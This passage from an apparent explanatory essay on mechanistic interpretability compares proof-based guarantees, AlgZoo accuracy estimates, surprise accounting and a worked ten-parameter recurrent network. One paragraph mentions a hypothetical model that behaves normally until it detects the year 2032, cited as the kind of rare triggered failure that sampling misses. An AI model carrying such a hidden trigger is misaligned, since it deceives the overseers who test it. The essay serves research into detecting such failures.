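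Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The proof based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every one of them. The proof based on their own explanation guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average and took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. Its guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and zero for about as many. When they inspected the failures, they found that 45 networks did not fit their explanation. In some, `a` varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. The remaining 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent.

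The test showed that the new explanation was wrong for nearly half the networks. Comparing the neurons with the earlier descriptions could not have shown this, because the neurons of all 100 networks matched both descriptions. Causal interventions were less informative than the test. Wu and colleagues took a network that the coset account can't describe and repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support that account. The results pointed in the same direction as before.

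The new explanation also solved a puzzle in the earlier data, where networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs a set of only five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

But a guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the account describes real features of the neurons, and that some worst-case assumptions in their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

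### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case estimates might avoid the problem of accumulating errors. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had worked on a problem close to causal scrubbing, has adopted this approach. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The challenge is to produce a mechanistic estimate of each network's accuracy, which means deriving it from the weights rather than generalising from a sample of runs. Unlike a proof, the estimate may be too high or too low.

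One way to judge an estimate is to compare its average squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to improve on. If a network is right 95 per cent of the time, a thousand random inputs are usually enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that, given suitable hints about a network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling.

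Sampling is much weaker when failures are rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a failure that requires three independent conditions, each true of one input in a million. Finding one failure would take around 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million inputs in all, and multiply the results.

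The other way to judge an estimate is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains. A check that random weights would pass half the time adds one bit. If the network's actual accuracy is still surprising after the explanation, that adds more bits. If only one random network in 2⁴⁰ would perform as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits of selection. The Center counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits training supplied.

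### The ten-parameter network

The smallest network in its case study reads two numbers, x0 and x1, and has to give the position of the second largest, which here is simply the smaller. It is a recurrent network with two hidden units, and it gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. A version with hand-picked weights does the task perfectly:

```
p = ReLU(x0)               q = ReLU(−x0)
P = ReLU(x1 − p + q)       Q = ReLU(p − q − x1)
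score0 = P − Q             score1 = Q − P
```

Since p − q equals x0, P is positive when x1 is larger and Q is positive when x0 is larger. For the numbers 3 and 5, P is 2 and Q is 0, so position 0, which holds the smaller number, correctly gets the higher score.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. When the two numbers are far enough apart, only one of P and Q is active, and the answer is right. When they are close together, both are active, and the difference between the two scores is

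```
score1 − score0 = a0·x0 − a1·x1
```

To be right every time, the network would need a0 and a1 to be equal. They differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network switches its answer along a line slightly tilted from x0 = x1. It is wrong on the inputs between the two lines. The tilt is half of 2⁻¹¹ in radians, and there are two such slivers, one for positive numbers and one for negative. The inputs are random with every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is

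```
2 × (2⁻¹¹ / 2) / 2π  =  1 / (2π × 2¹¹)  ≈  1 / 13,000
```

This estimate is very close to the measured rate and takes only a handful of operations to compute. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size
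- 4 bits for which of a0 and a1 is larger in each of the four regions where only one unit is active
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a0 and a1 in the two regions where both are active, at 11 bits each.

The Center thinks training plausibly supplied about as many bits, so it regards the network as fully understood. But it didn't measure that number, so its claim rests partly on judgement. The comparison with sampling doesn't depend on this judgement.

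### From 32 parameters to 432

The method used for the smallest network divides the possible inputs into regions and checks them one at a time, but the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time, the Center's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand this network.

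They have not managed the same for a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They could describe five of its 16 hidden neurons. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three hold similar quantities. They used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 99 per cent. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, and they had no way to account for the errors in their approximations, so they couldn't use the hand-built network to estimate the trained network's accuracy.

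They posed the 432-parameter network as an open challenge, and readers have since posted partial solutions. One reader approximated the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network becomes perfectly accurate when every input except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. This reader also found that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large input, so the remaining steps can be merged into a single linear step. Neither solution derives the network's accuracy from its weights.

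The Center has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights by tracking the statistics of the activations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. AIcrowd, which hosts a contest on this problem with the Center, says that such methods break down as networks get deeper and describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

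Estimates of this kind don't involve a program that a person could read. The Center says its approach is mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability. A good estimate therefore supports a program description only if someone derived the estimate from that program.

### Whether an explanation has to meet this standard

One could object that requiring a derivation asks too much of an explanation. Nobody has derived GPT-2's accuracy from the three-step rule for indirect objects, yet Wang and colleagues used the rule to find sentences on which the model often fails. The coset account correctly describes how individual neurons behave, but the accuracy it guarantees is zero. If a full derivation is out of reach even for a network with 432 parameters, requiring one would rule out every explanation of a language model, including useful ones.

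The standard allows for degrees, which partly answers this objection. A proof can use the explanation where it is good and check the rest by brute force, though this makes the proof longer, and a rough estimate can still be compared with sampling. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, whereas other methods often give simplicity too little weight. The standard has also exposed gaps that other tests missed. Wu and colleagues, for example, used it to find that their own explanation failed for 45 of their 100 networks.

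The Center adds that language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand these networks. This argument applies only to researchers with that ambition. Someone who claims only that a certain head copies names doesn't need to derive an accuracy, and a failed derivation would be weak evidence against the claim. But it is fair to ask for the calculation when a researcher claims that a program accounts for a network's accuracy, or that it rules out some rare failure, because those are claims about numbers.
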